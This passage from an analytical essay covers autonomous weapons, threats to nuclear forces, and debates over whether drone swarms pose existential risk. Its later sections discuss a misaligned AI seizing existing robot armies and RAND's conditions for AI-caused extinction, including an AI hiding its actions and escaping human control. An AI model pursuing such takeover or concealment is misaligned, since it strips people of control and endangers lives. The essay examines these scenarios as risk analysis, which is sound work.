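Missile submarines are the most secure nuclear forces because they can hide in a very large area of ocean. A submarine that moves at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2,400 kilometres of its starting point after ten days. In open ocean, that is an area of about 18 million square kilometres, slightly larger than Russia.

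Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper autonomous naval drones could track these submarines, which might make a first strike look more likely to succeed. The main obstacle is that light and most radio waves travel only short distances through seawater, so the drones would have to rely mainly on sound, and missile submarines are very quiet. An underwater drone that did find one would also have trouble reporting it without surfacing.

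A drone could more realistically wait outside a port and follow a submarine as it leaves. The Sea Hunter, an uncrewed American ship launched in 2016, came out of a programme to trail quiet diesel submarines in this way. A navy could respond with escorts, or with decoys that sound like the submarine. It could also sink the drone, and Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that this would anger the drone's owner less than losing a crewed ship would. But if a navy suddenly cleared all the drones outside its ports during a crisis, the other side might think it was preparing for war.

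Tracking threatens some countries more than others. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and it normally has only one or two on patrol. An enemy would have to follow far fewer submarines to threaten Britain's ability to retaliate than to threaten America's. However, *A hole in the nuclear umbrella?* (Desmaele and Cooper, 2026) concludes that Britain, France, Russia and the United States all still have secure second-strike capabilities, though it acknowledges recent doubts about whether some retaliatory forces can survive advances in sensing.

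Submarines are much easier to attack in port than at sea. In December 2025 Ukraine said an underwater drone had hit a Russian diesel submarine in the harbour at Novorossiysk, though Russia denied any damage. A similar attack on a missile submarine could destroy many more warheads than an attack on a few bombers, but it would not affect submarines already at sea.

### Radars and shared command systems

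Early-warning radars are large, fragile and impossible to move, so even a small drone can damage one. In May 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian radars that detect nuclear missiles, including one at Armavir in the south. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, blamed American support and threatened an "asymmetrical" response, according to CSIS, but nothing close to a nuclear response followed.

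Damage to an early-warning radar can reduce the time leaders have to decide whether to launch, even though it destroys no nuclear weapons. If the radar normally gives 15 minutes' warning and the remaining sensors give only five, a government that plans to launch before enemy missiles land loses two-thirds of its time to check for a false alarm. It might also take the attack on the radar as a sign that missiles are coming.

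Russia has other radars, as well as satellites, so losing one radar leaves a gap in its warning system but does not disable it. The radar at Armavir faces south-west, not towards the main American missile fields. A country whose submarines and mobile missiles can survive an attack also does not need to launch on warning. Attacks on radars are therefore most dangerous when combined with a threat to the nuclear weapons themselves.

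Autonomous weapons could make such an attack by mistake. A radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy could strike a radar used to detect nuclear missiles unless someone has programmed it to exclude that radar.

Many systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The Russian crews that fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine also train to fire nuclear ones from the same bombers, according to Missile Matters. Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to destroy those bombers, but Russia could see the raid as an attack on its nuclear forces. A satellite or communications centre that carries orders to both kinds of force creates the same problem. Maas and colleagues note that the risk varies by country, since China has missiles that can serve either purpose, while Britain's nuclear command system does not support conventional operations.

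Nuclear command systems have some protection against small drones, which can damage antennas but can do little to a deep bunker. Nuclear powers also usually have backup command posts and several ways to send orders. Drones alone are therefore unlikely to prevent retaliation, but leaders could still fear that someone is trying to use them that way.

In May 2025 India hit Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. This strike is closer to the dangerous case than Operation Spiderweb was, because both sides had nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear war may have helped end the fighting soon afterwards, but it did not prevent the strike.

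Some analysts want to use conventional weapons against nuclear forces deliberately. Massa suggests that drones might help the United States threaten China's growing arsenal without building as many nuclear weapons. Desmaele and Cooper recommend that European countries deter Russia with conventional long-range missiles instead of new options for limited nuclear war. They argue that these missiles would be less likely to cause escalation, which is probably true compared with tactical nuclear weapons. But their proposed targets include airfields, and some Russian airfields hold nuclear-capable bombers. Massa's idea carries a similar risk, since drones that could threaten China's missiles would give China a reason to disperse those missiles or plan to fire them early.

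### Six ways AI could raise nuclear risk

Maas and colleagues list six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely. Most of them do not need autonomous weapons.

| Route | What could go wrong | Role of autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear decisions | Software authorises a launch or picks targets that nobody checks | No drones, but the nuclear missiles themselves could become autonomous weapons |
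| Pressure on human decisions | Faster fighting, or fear of an enemy's AI, leads to rushed choices | One possible cause |
| AI in surrounding systems | Errors spread from power grids, intelligence computers or vehicles that carry warheads | Usually none |
| False or confusing information | Disinformation misleads leaders, perhaps on behalf of a third country | None |
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | AI helps hackers disrupt warning or communications | None |
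| Wider effects on stability | Drones track submarines or wait near missiles; governments rush unsafe AI into service | Direct, if the drones are armed and choose targets |

The sixth route most closely resembles Operation Spiderweb. Maas and colleagues warn that drones stationed near nuclear forces could alarm the other side even if they were only there to watch, because they could also help with a first strike. The other side may also be unable to tell whether the drones are armed.

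The first route has attracted the most attention, though few governments seem to want it. Maas and colleagues found that American officials had ruled it out and that Chinese military AI programmes did not appear to focus on it. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once switched on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles semi-automatically, with a few human operators still involved, if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin. Soviet leaders knew that Perimeter could retaliate even if they were dead, which could reduce the pressure to fire early. But a fault could have been catastrophic.

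The fifth route looks more serious now than when Maas and colleagues wrote, soon after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. At the time, they saw no evidence that states were systematically using AI for cyberattacks. AI models have since become much better at breaking into computer networks, but they can also help defenders find weaknesses first, so the overall effect on nuclear command systems is unclear.

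Fear of future AI could also lead to war, even if nobody had built an autonomous weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. If governments believe that AGI would let its first owner dominate everyone else, they may attack a rival to stop it from developing AGI first.

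### Promises of human control

Governments have made promises about the first route but very few about the others. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was narrower, covering the decision but not the information behind it. Russia's doctrine reserves the decision for the president and does not mention AI.

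These promises are useful, but other countries cannot easily check them without access to highly secret software. A president could also make the final decision based almost entirely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. The 2022 wording addresses this problem better than the others, though "human control" could still mean an officer who approves whatever the software reports.

None of these promises restricts conventional drones near nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have gone further by promising not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of them every New Year's Day. A Foreign Affairs article proposes that other countries make similar pledges, which could eventually cover all military nuclear facilities.

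This is difficult because many of these facilities are also used in conventional wars. Russia's bombers were launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine could hardly have promised not to attack their bases. A pledge that covered only nuclear warhead storage sites would be easier to accept, but it would not have prevented Operation Spiderweb.

Countries can also protect their nuclear forces without an agreement. General Thomas Bussiere, then in charge of America's nuclear bombers, said after the raid that the Air Force already had counter-drone systems around its strategic bases. CSIS still sees gaps in the defence of American territory, partly because several agencies share responsibility and the armed forces need clearer legal powers to act at home. Massa recommends building hardened aircraft shelters, preparing backup airfields and keeping some bombers in the air during a crisis.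 Shelters can stop small drones, though they would not survive a nuclear attack. Unlike bombers taking off, they do not look like preparations for war.

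## Claims of existential risk and their critics

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The deadliest drone attacks on record have killed around a hundred people each. Claims that autonomous weapons are an existential risk are therefore about weapons that nobody has built yet, or about events that today's weapons might trigger. A few writers ask whether drones could kill nearly everyone directly. Others argue that these weapons could help start a great war, let a small group seize power, or fall under the control of an AI that people can no longer stop.

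### Mass casualties, global catastrophe and extinction

An attack can cause mass casualties and still fall far short of a global catastrophe. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not qualify as a global catastrophe, while one with ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would. Maas and colleagues set the threshold in between, requiring at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within several years at most. Drones that killed a million people in a single city would therefore not meet their definition.

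Other writers set a much higher threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 830 million people, though it need not kill them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that people often group together as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even if everyone lived in comfort.

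Extinction would mean the deaths of all 8.3 billion people alive, more than 8,000 times the threshold of one million. The last survivors would also be much harder to kill than the first victims, because they would be scattered and would know about the danger.

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse these thresholds. Some people show that drones could devastate a city and conclude that civilisation is at stake, while others show that they could not kill everyone and conclude that there is little to worry about. Sienicki and Sienicki give a useful rule against both mistakes: evidence for one step towards disaster does not automatically support the next.

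### Turchin's model: one drone per person

Alexey Turchin wrote *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* in early 2018, soon after the film *Slaughterbots* came out, to estimate what it would take to kill everyone with drones. His basic model deliberately ignores defences and motives. It assumes that each drone destroys itself and kills one person, so killing ten billion people, somewhat more than the world's population, would require ten billion drones. The cheapest small drones with cameras then cost $30 on the trading site Alibaba, which brings the total to $300 billion, excluding the cost of delivering the drones to their targets.

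Turchin considers that sum out of reach even for superpowers, and concludes that current drones pose no global risk. But the calculation shows only that these drones could not kill everyone. On the same assumptions, enough drones to kill a million people would cost $30 million, which some terrorist groups could afford.

The table compares his assumptions with less generous ones. The last column assumes that each drone costs $400, the low end for a basic attack drone in Ukraine, and that one person dies for every ten drones, a rough guess based on the attacks around Kherson.

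| Deaths | $30 per drone, one drone per death | $400 per drone, ten drones per death |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 million | $400 million |
| 1 million (Maas and colleagues' threshold) | $30 million | $4 billion |
| 10 million (Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold) | $300 million | $40 billion |
| 10 billion (everyone, in Turchin's model) | $300 billion | $40 trillion |

Even in the last column, a rich state could afford the ten million drones it would need to kill a million people. Ukraine makes about that many drones in a year. The purchase price therefore does not rule out a global catastrophe, though it does seem to rule out extinction. The table's figures are also based on every drone being as deadly as the first. In practice, later drones would kill fewer people because people would hide and defenders would learn to stop the attacks.

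Delivery is a bigger obstacle than price. The drones in Turchin's model can fly for about ten minutes and cover one or two kilometres, so something else has to carry them close to their victims. He expects these carriers to cost even more than the drones. He estimates that a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes and that only large cargo ships could move them. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes and would have to reach every inhabited place on earth. Turchin accepts that people on remote islands and in submarines might survive.

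### How Turchin's forecasts have held up

Turchin expected drones to become much cheaper and more numerous within about ten years. He cited a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021 and that sales would double every two years. Maas and colleagues cite figures that put actual sales at about five million in 2020. If the forecast had been right, sales would now be close to 380 million a year. Military production has grown enormously since then, but Ukraine's ten million drones and Russia's claimed capacity for 5.5 million are far below that number.

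His price forecast has been less accurate. He thought the price could fall to $10 even without exotic manufacturing, and might then fall to $1. His rule of thumb was that unit costs fall sevenfold when production rises a thousandfold. By that rule, cutting the price of today's $400 to $500 attack drone to $10 would require production to grow by a factor of roughly 500,000 to a million. Making more of the same drones will never get the price that low, so someone would have to invent a much smaller and simpler weapon that could still find and kill a person.

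Turchin sets out four conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives late compared with narrower AI and with progress in manufacturing.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at less than $1 each.
- Defences lag behind.
- The great powers develop swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

The first condition is there because a superintelligent AI might arrive before anyone could build such swarms, which would make them a minor concern by comparison. That condition looks less likely to hold than it did in 2018, since AI models have advanced very quickly while attack drones still cost hundreds of dollars. The second has clearly not been met. The third has held at some times and not others, as Ukraine's changing interception rates show. On the fourth, armies buy drones mainly to fight other armies and damage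 infrastructure, and no government is known to have built swarms to threaten a whole population.

Turchin concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to be an existential risk, and puts the chance at about 1 per cent. He does not derive this figure from the model or say what period it covers, so it is best read as "unlikely but not impossible". In his scenario, extinction would require an enormous stockpile of drones and then an accidental order to attack all humans.

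He is more worried about a world war in which drones add to the damage from nuclear and biological weapons. He argues that if such a war killed nine-tenths of humanity, the remaining tenth could still recover, but several disasters together might kill the last survivors or destroy the technology they need. This scenario is more plausible than a world with ten billion drones. However, the other weapons would do most of the killing, and a war on that scale would probably also destroy the factories, power supplies and transport that drones depend on. To decide whether humanity survived, drones would have to keep working for months or years after the society that built them had collapsed, which no small attack drone can do.

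### Maas and colleagues on cost and production

A threshold of a million deaths across several regions is much lower than Turchin's, but Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could reach it soon because of the production and cost limits mentioned earlier.

On production, Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate by the defence publisher Jane's that the world would buy just over 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine now makes that many drones in less than two hours, although most are far smaller than the aircraft Jane's was counting. Maas and colleagues acknowledged that a motivated state might greatly increase production, especially in a war against an equal opponent. They also wrote that an attack on the scale of a global catastrophe could become feasible if the entire commercial drone industry, which then made about five million drones a year, switched to weapons. Ukraine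 now makes about twice that number each year.

On cost, they argue that states have better ways to kill on this scale. The chapter's abstract calls swarms "uncompetitive" with existing weapons of mass destruction, while the main text says more cautiously that they may be less cost-effective, "but not dramatically so". It compares the cost of nuclear weapons with an estimate by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that mass production could cut the price of a small lethal drone to $100. If half of them failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million.

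An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million. Aguirre estimates that a 100-kiloton explosion over central San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If one B61 killed that many people, each death would cost about $25, or $235 including the full cost of a $42 million bomber. Aguirre's drones would therefore cost roughly two to sixteen times as much per death as nuclear weapons. If each drone cost $400 and each death took ten drones, they would cost 17 to 160 times as much.

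These are the costs of one more bomb for a country that already knows how to make them. A country without nuclear weapons would first have to spend billions of dollars and obtain uranium or plutonium, which other governments watch closely. Maas and colleagues accept that swarms might appeal to such a country because they are easier to get. The cost comparison explains why the United States or Russia would have little use for a city-killing swarm, but it is a much less convincing reason to think the same of a middle-sized power with a large electronics industry.

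Maas and colleagues also doubt that terrorists could prepare attacks in several parts of the world undetected. Drones might instead attack infrastructure on which many countries depend, but they point out that this would not necessarily require autonomous weapons and might not cause a million deaths. They leave open two exceptions that need more research: using autonomous weapons to deliver other weapons of mass destruction, and using them for large-scale repression or genocide. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* similarly ranks autonomous drones as an intermediate-term danger, behind AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks.

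For swarms to become a global catastrophic risk by themselves, a state would have to want to kill civilians on several continents and have no better weapon for it. It would also have to move millions of drones into place before its victims could react. Cheaper drones would make only some of these conditions easier to meet.

### Aguirre's case for taking the weapons seriously

In 2020 Aguirre tried to persuade people who worry about existential risk that they were neglecting autonomous weapons. The estimate of $400 per death was part of his case. He argued that a weapon of mass destruction is one that lets a single person cause many deaths with very little help, and that small anti-personnel drones would meet this definition. Like Stuart Russell, he was mainly concerned that autonomy lets killing scale.

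Kyle Bogosian had argued the opposite three years earlier in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, which urged effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, not to campaign against these weapons. He had served in an artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting on a research proposal for the US Army. In the online discussion of Aguirre's article, he doubted that cheap drones could kill on such a scale, because most people in a city are indoors at any given time, they would soon hear about an attack, and the drones would quickly run out of power. He added that no terrorist group could produce hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons, and that nobody seemed to be developing weapons like those in *Slaughterbots*, although the film was three years old.

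The reply was that Turkey's Kargu drone already showed how feasible such weapons were, and that the main danger came from smaller states that might make or buy them. It also pointed out that Bogosian had assumed offensive technology would be weak. His point about the lack of development is now much weaker, because armies build small attack drones by the million and have begun to use autonomous ones. His points about shelter and range remain stronger. Even if Aguirre were completely right about price, this part of his case would establish a danger of mass casualties, and perhaps of global catastrophe if many states bought such weapons, but not of extinction.

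### How much extra risk of nuclear war would matter

Aguirre's argument about war involves far more deaths. He thinks autonomous weapons could make conflicts more frequent and more likely to escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war. He assumes a large nuclear war would kill 1 to 7 billion people, and uses estimates of 0.5 to 20 per cent for the chance of one in the next few decades. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth (from 10 to 11 per cent, for example), the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 150 million.

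Bogosian replied that robots would also save lives. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars between states or between states and rebels. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives in 30 years. He thought Aguirre's estimate of a one-tenth increase was too pessimistic, but conceded that such an increase would outweigh the lives saved, and that the effect on nuclear war mattered much more than some of the direct effects.

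The two estimates can be combined to find how small an increase in the chance of nuclear war would cancel the benefit. Let *P* be the chance of nuclear war without autonomous weapons, *M* the number of deaths it would cause and *L* the number of lives saved in other wars. The harm exceeds the benefit when the proportional increase in *P* is greater than

*L* / (*P* × *M*)

Bogosian suggests 10 per cent and 4 billion as middling values for *P* and *M*. The break-even increase is then 650,000 divided by 400 million, or about 0.16 per cent, which would raise the chance of nuclear war from 10 per cent to 10.016 per cent. The break-even increase is 13 per cent with the lowest of Aguirre's figures and about 0.05 per cent with the highest.

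Nobody can measure a change as small as 0.16 per cent. The same arithmetic would favour autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war even slightly less likely, which Bogosian considers possible. He argues that clashes between machines should be easier to settle because a government can pay compensation for a lost machine but not for a dead soldier. Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments with officers who lost a drone support this, but there is also evidence that leaders take more risks when they have fewer soldiers to lose. The argument about war therefore depends almost entirely on whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the overall chance of nuclear war. Drone threats to bombers, radars and submarines are a better reason to expect an increase than small clashes between machines.

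In his 2017 article, Bogosian also tried to estimate the effect on ordinary wars. Assuming that half of all war deaths are civilian, he calculated that robots would increase total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total burden of war. This could easily be true for a rich democracy fighting a distant war of choice. A country fighting for its survival would worry more about losing its territory. Bogosian expected robots to do more good in wars of national defence than in foreign interventions.

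Even a nuclear war that killed several billion people would probably leave survivors. Aguirre's argument is therefore mainly about global catastrophe, and applies to existential risk only if civilisation could never recover from such a war.

### A rehearsal for governing AI

Aguirre's remaining argument is that an agreement on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing AGI, which holds even if the weapons are not especially deadly. Autonomous weapons and AGI both involve races between rivals, secrecy, and systems that people may not be able to predict or control. Most AI researchers oppose an arms race in autonomous weapons, and in 2020 few companies had a strong interest in one. Aguirre therefore saw these weapons as the easiest chance for military powers to show that they can agree on limits to AI.

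Bogosian questioned almost every part of this argument. He wrote that defence companies could lobby for the weapons, and that governments would become less willing to give them up as they proved more useful. He thought agreements on civilian AI or supercomputers might be easier to reach, and doubted that the treaty against landmines had taught anyone much about AGI. The reply was that the Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison, and that easier agreements would teach less because less is at stake. Other readers worried that a badly designed treaty would use up goodwill that later efforts to regulate AI would need.

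Events have mostly supported Bogosian's doubts about how easy this would be. Autonomous weapons have become useful in a major war, and the Pentagon wants to spend far more on them. Six years after Aguirre wrote, the Geneva conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument that may not be binding. Governments have also begun to discuss controlling AI without waiting for a weapons treaty, as Presidents Trump and Xi did in November.

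But a difficult negotiation could be good practice, and a treaty in 2028 would show that rivals can agree on military AI. The argument holds only if the skills and trust gained from limiting weapons carry over to AGI, which private companies are building largely for civilian use. Inspectors can count drones or visit a factory, but it is much harder to check what a company's latest model can do. Governments could also conclude from a failed treaty that their rivals will not accept limits on AI.

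### Seizing power without soldiers' consent

Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Bogosian's 2017 article, worried that a president who lost an election could use an army of robots to stay in office. Such a president would otherwise need people to carry out illegal orders. Soldiers and bodyguards would normally remove a president who refused to leave, but robots would obey whoever held the codes. Lee Sharkey, another commenter, argued that rulers with such weapons would no longer need the support of the people they govern, so they could crush dissent and go to war more easily.

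A third commenter extended the argument to peaceful protest. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found that peaceful movements often succeed because members of the regime change sides, as when police officers refuse to fire or officials stop cooperating. A robot cannot be persuaded to change sides unless someone has designed it to refuse orders.

Bogosian replied that governments already have far more firepower than rebels, and that fighting a rebellion depends more on information and public support than on weapons. This is a good answer for a long rebellion but less convincing for a coup, where a small force may need to hold a few buildings for only a few days. He conceded that robots with general intelligence could let leaders ignore the loyalty of their soldiers, but found this too speculative to plan for, and suggested that the robots could have ethical rules against killing their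 own country's people. Those rules would protect people only if leaders could not have the rules rewritten.

A secret plot is much harder to carry out when many people have to cooperate, because any one of them could stop it by exposing it. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody talks is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 participants, 37 per cent with 100, and 90 per cent with ten. Real people influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the example shows why replacing most of an army with machines could remove an important protection against dictatorship.

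Current weapons do not make this possible. Hitting a target with a small attack drone still takes three to six people, and drones cannot guard a ministry, arrest a judge or run a prison. A ruler could use them to frighten crowds off the streets, but would still need police, technicians and officials, any of whom could refuse. The danger would be much greater if robots could do most of the physical work of soldiers and police, and if one person could command them all. Governments could reduce it by dividing control over such forces, for example by requiring orders from more than one institution. Miller suggested giving every citizen a cryptographic key to vote on what the robots do, but recognized that a majority could then use the robots against a minority.

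A dictatorship enforced by robots in one country would be a disaster for its people, but not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie use that term for a totalitarian regime that is stable and that nobody can remove. To reach that point, the rulers would also have to settle their succession, survive rivalries among themselves, and conquer or outlast every free country. Robots that never rebel would make such a regime more durable but would not solve these other problems.

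### When an AI takes over armed machines

Turchin worries that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers meant to give it, might take over weapons that people have already built. He points out that if a large robotic army already existed, the AI could be less capable than most accounts of AI takeover assume, because it would not have to invent its own weapons. It might need little more than a program that tells the army to find a human, kill the human and repeat.

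Bogosian thinks that a ban on autonomous weapons would not help much against a superintelligent AI, which could manipulate people, hack other systems or build its own robots. He also expects a weapon with human-level reasoning to be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier would be, but current autonomous drones have no such judgement. His first point is compatible with Turchin's, since existing weapons would make little difference to an AI that can build better ones and would matter most to an AI that is good at breaking into computers but cannot yet build much in the physical world.

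Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, study a similar danger from civilian robots. They warn that millions of robots, cars and drones may one day be "a software update away" from serving an enemy or a misaligned AGI. The greatest danger would come from robots that move easily, have skilful hands and carry enough computing power to run an advanced AI. They recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, allowing software updates only at authorised charging stations, and banning armed AGI robots from civilian use. They explicitly exclude robots that states build for war, so their paper does not assess autonomous weapons.

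Their use of "catastrophic" also shows how thresholds can shift. For organised groups, the term covers several attacks with mass casualties. In their main example, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, a million people live or work in the area at risk. That figure counts people exposed to danger rather than deaths, so the example falls well short of the threshold that Maas and colleagues use.

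A rogue AI would have difficulty using today's military drones as an army. Different companies make them with different software, and armies keep many in boxes without charged batteries. Most can attack only once, and people have to arm and launch them. A weapon with no radio link also cannot receive a hijacker's orders in flight, though someone could tamper with its software beforehand, and nobody could then call it back. The danger would grow if armies connected large numbers of weapons to one command system, used the same software in all of them, and automated their charging, arming and repair. Commanders may want the first two changes because they would also make an army more efficient.

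Some published scenarios leave out these practical problems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses a fictional story in which a superintelligent AI develops bioweapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. Its authors acknowledge that some readers may find the exact route unrealistic. Such a model can help organise thinking about where to intervene, but it is not evidence that drones could do what the story requires. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario, also published in 2025, an AI controls robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power supplies.

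### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that there was no scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested this against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

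They concluded that even all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team did find extinction plausible through engineered disease or through gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, but thought either would be immensely difficult. An AI would need all of four things to succeed:

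- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people

Vermeer's article does not mention armed drones, but its reasoning also applies to drone swarms. Scattered survivors are even harder to reach with weapons that have to find each person than with a disease that spreads by itself.

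Drones could contribute mainly to the second requirement, control over physical systems. In principle they might also help with the last stage of an extinction, since Vermeer says an AI would have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. But the fourth requirement would then be the hardest to meet, because an AI that hunted survivors with drones would need working mines, factories and power stations after nearly all the workers were dead. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records one sceptic's view that an AI dependent on human infrastructure would stop working if civilisation collapsed, leaving some people alive. This argument would fail if robots could maintain the whole supply chain, and progress in robotics makes that more conceivable than it was a few years ago.

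Critics at the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, think RAND studied the wrong problem. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. Once an AI had control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

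This is a fair criticism of any study that counts only direct deaths. At the Dutch rate, the whole world would surrender after about a million deaths, the same number that Maas and colleagues use to define a global catastrophe. But besides bombing the Netherlands, Germany had already invaded it with an army, and had soldiers and officials ready to occupy the country and enforce orders. Ukraine has suffered far more civilian deaths from drones and other weapons without surrendering. The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years, when other armies defeated Germany. For the Observatory's argument to hold, an AI would have to govern billions of people through machines or loyal human helpers, and prevent anyone from ever taking back control.
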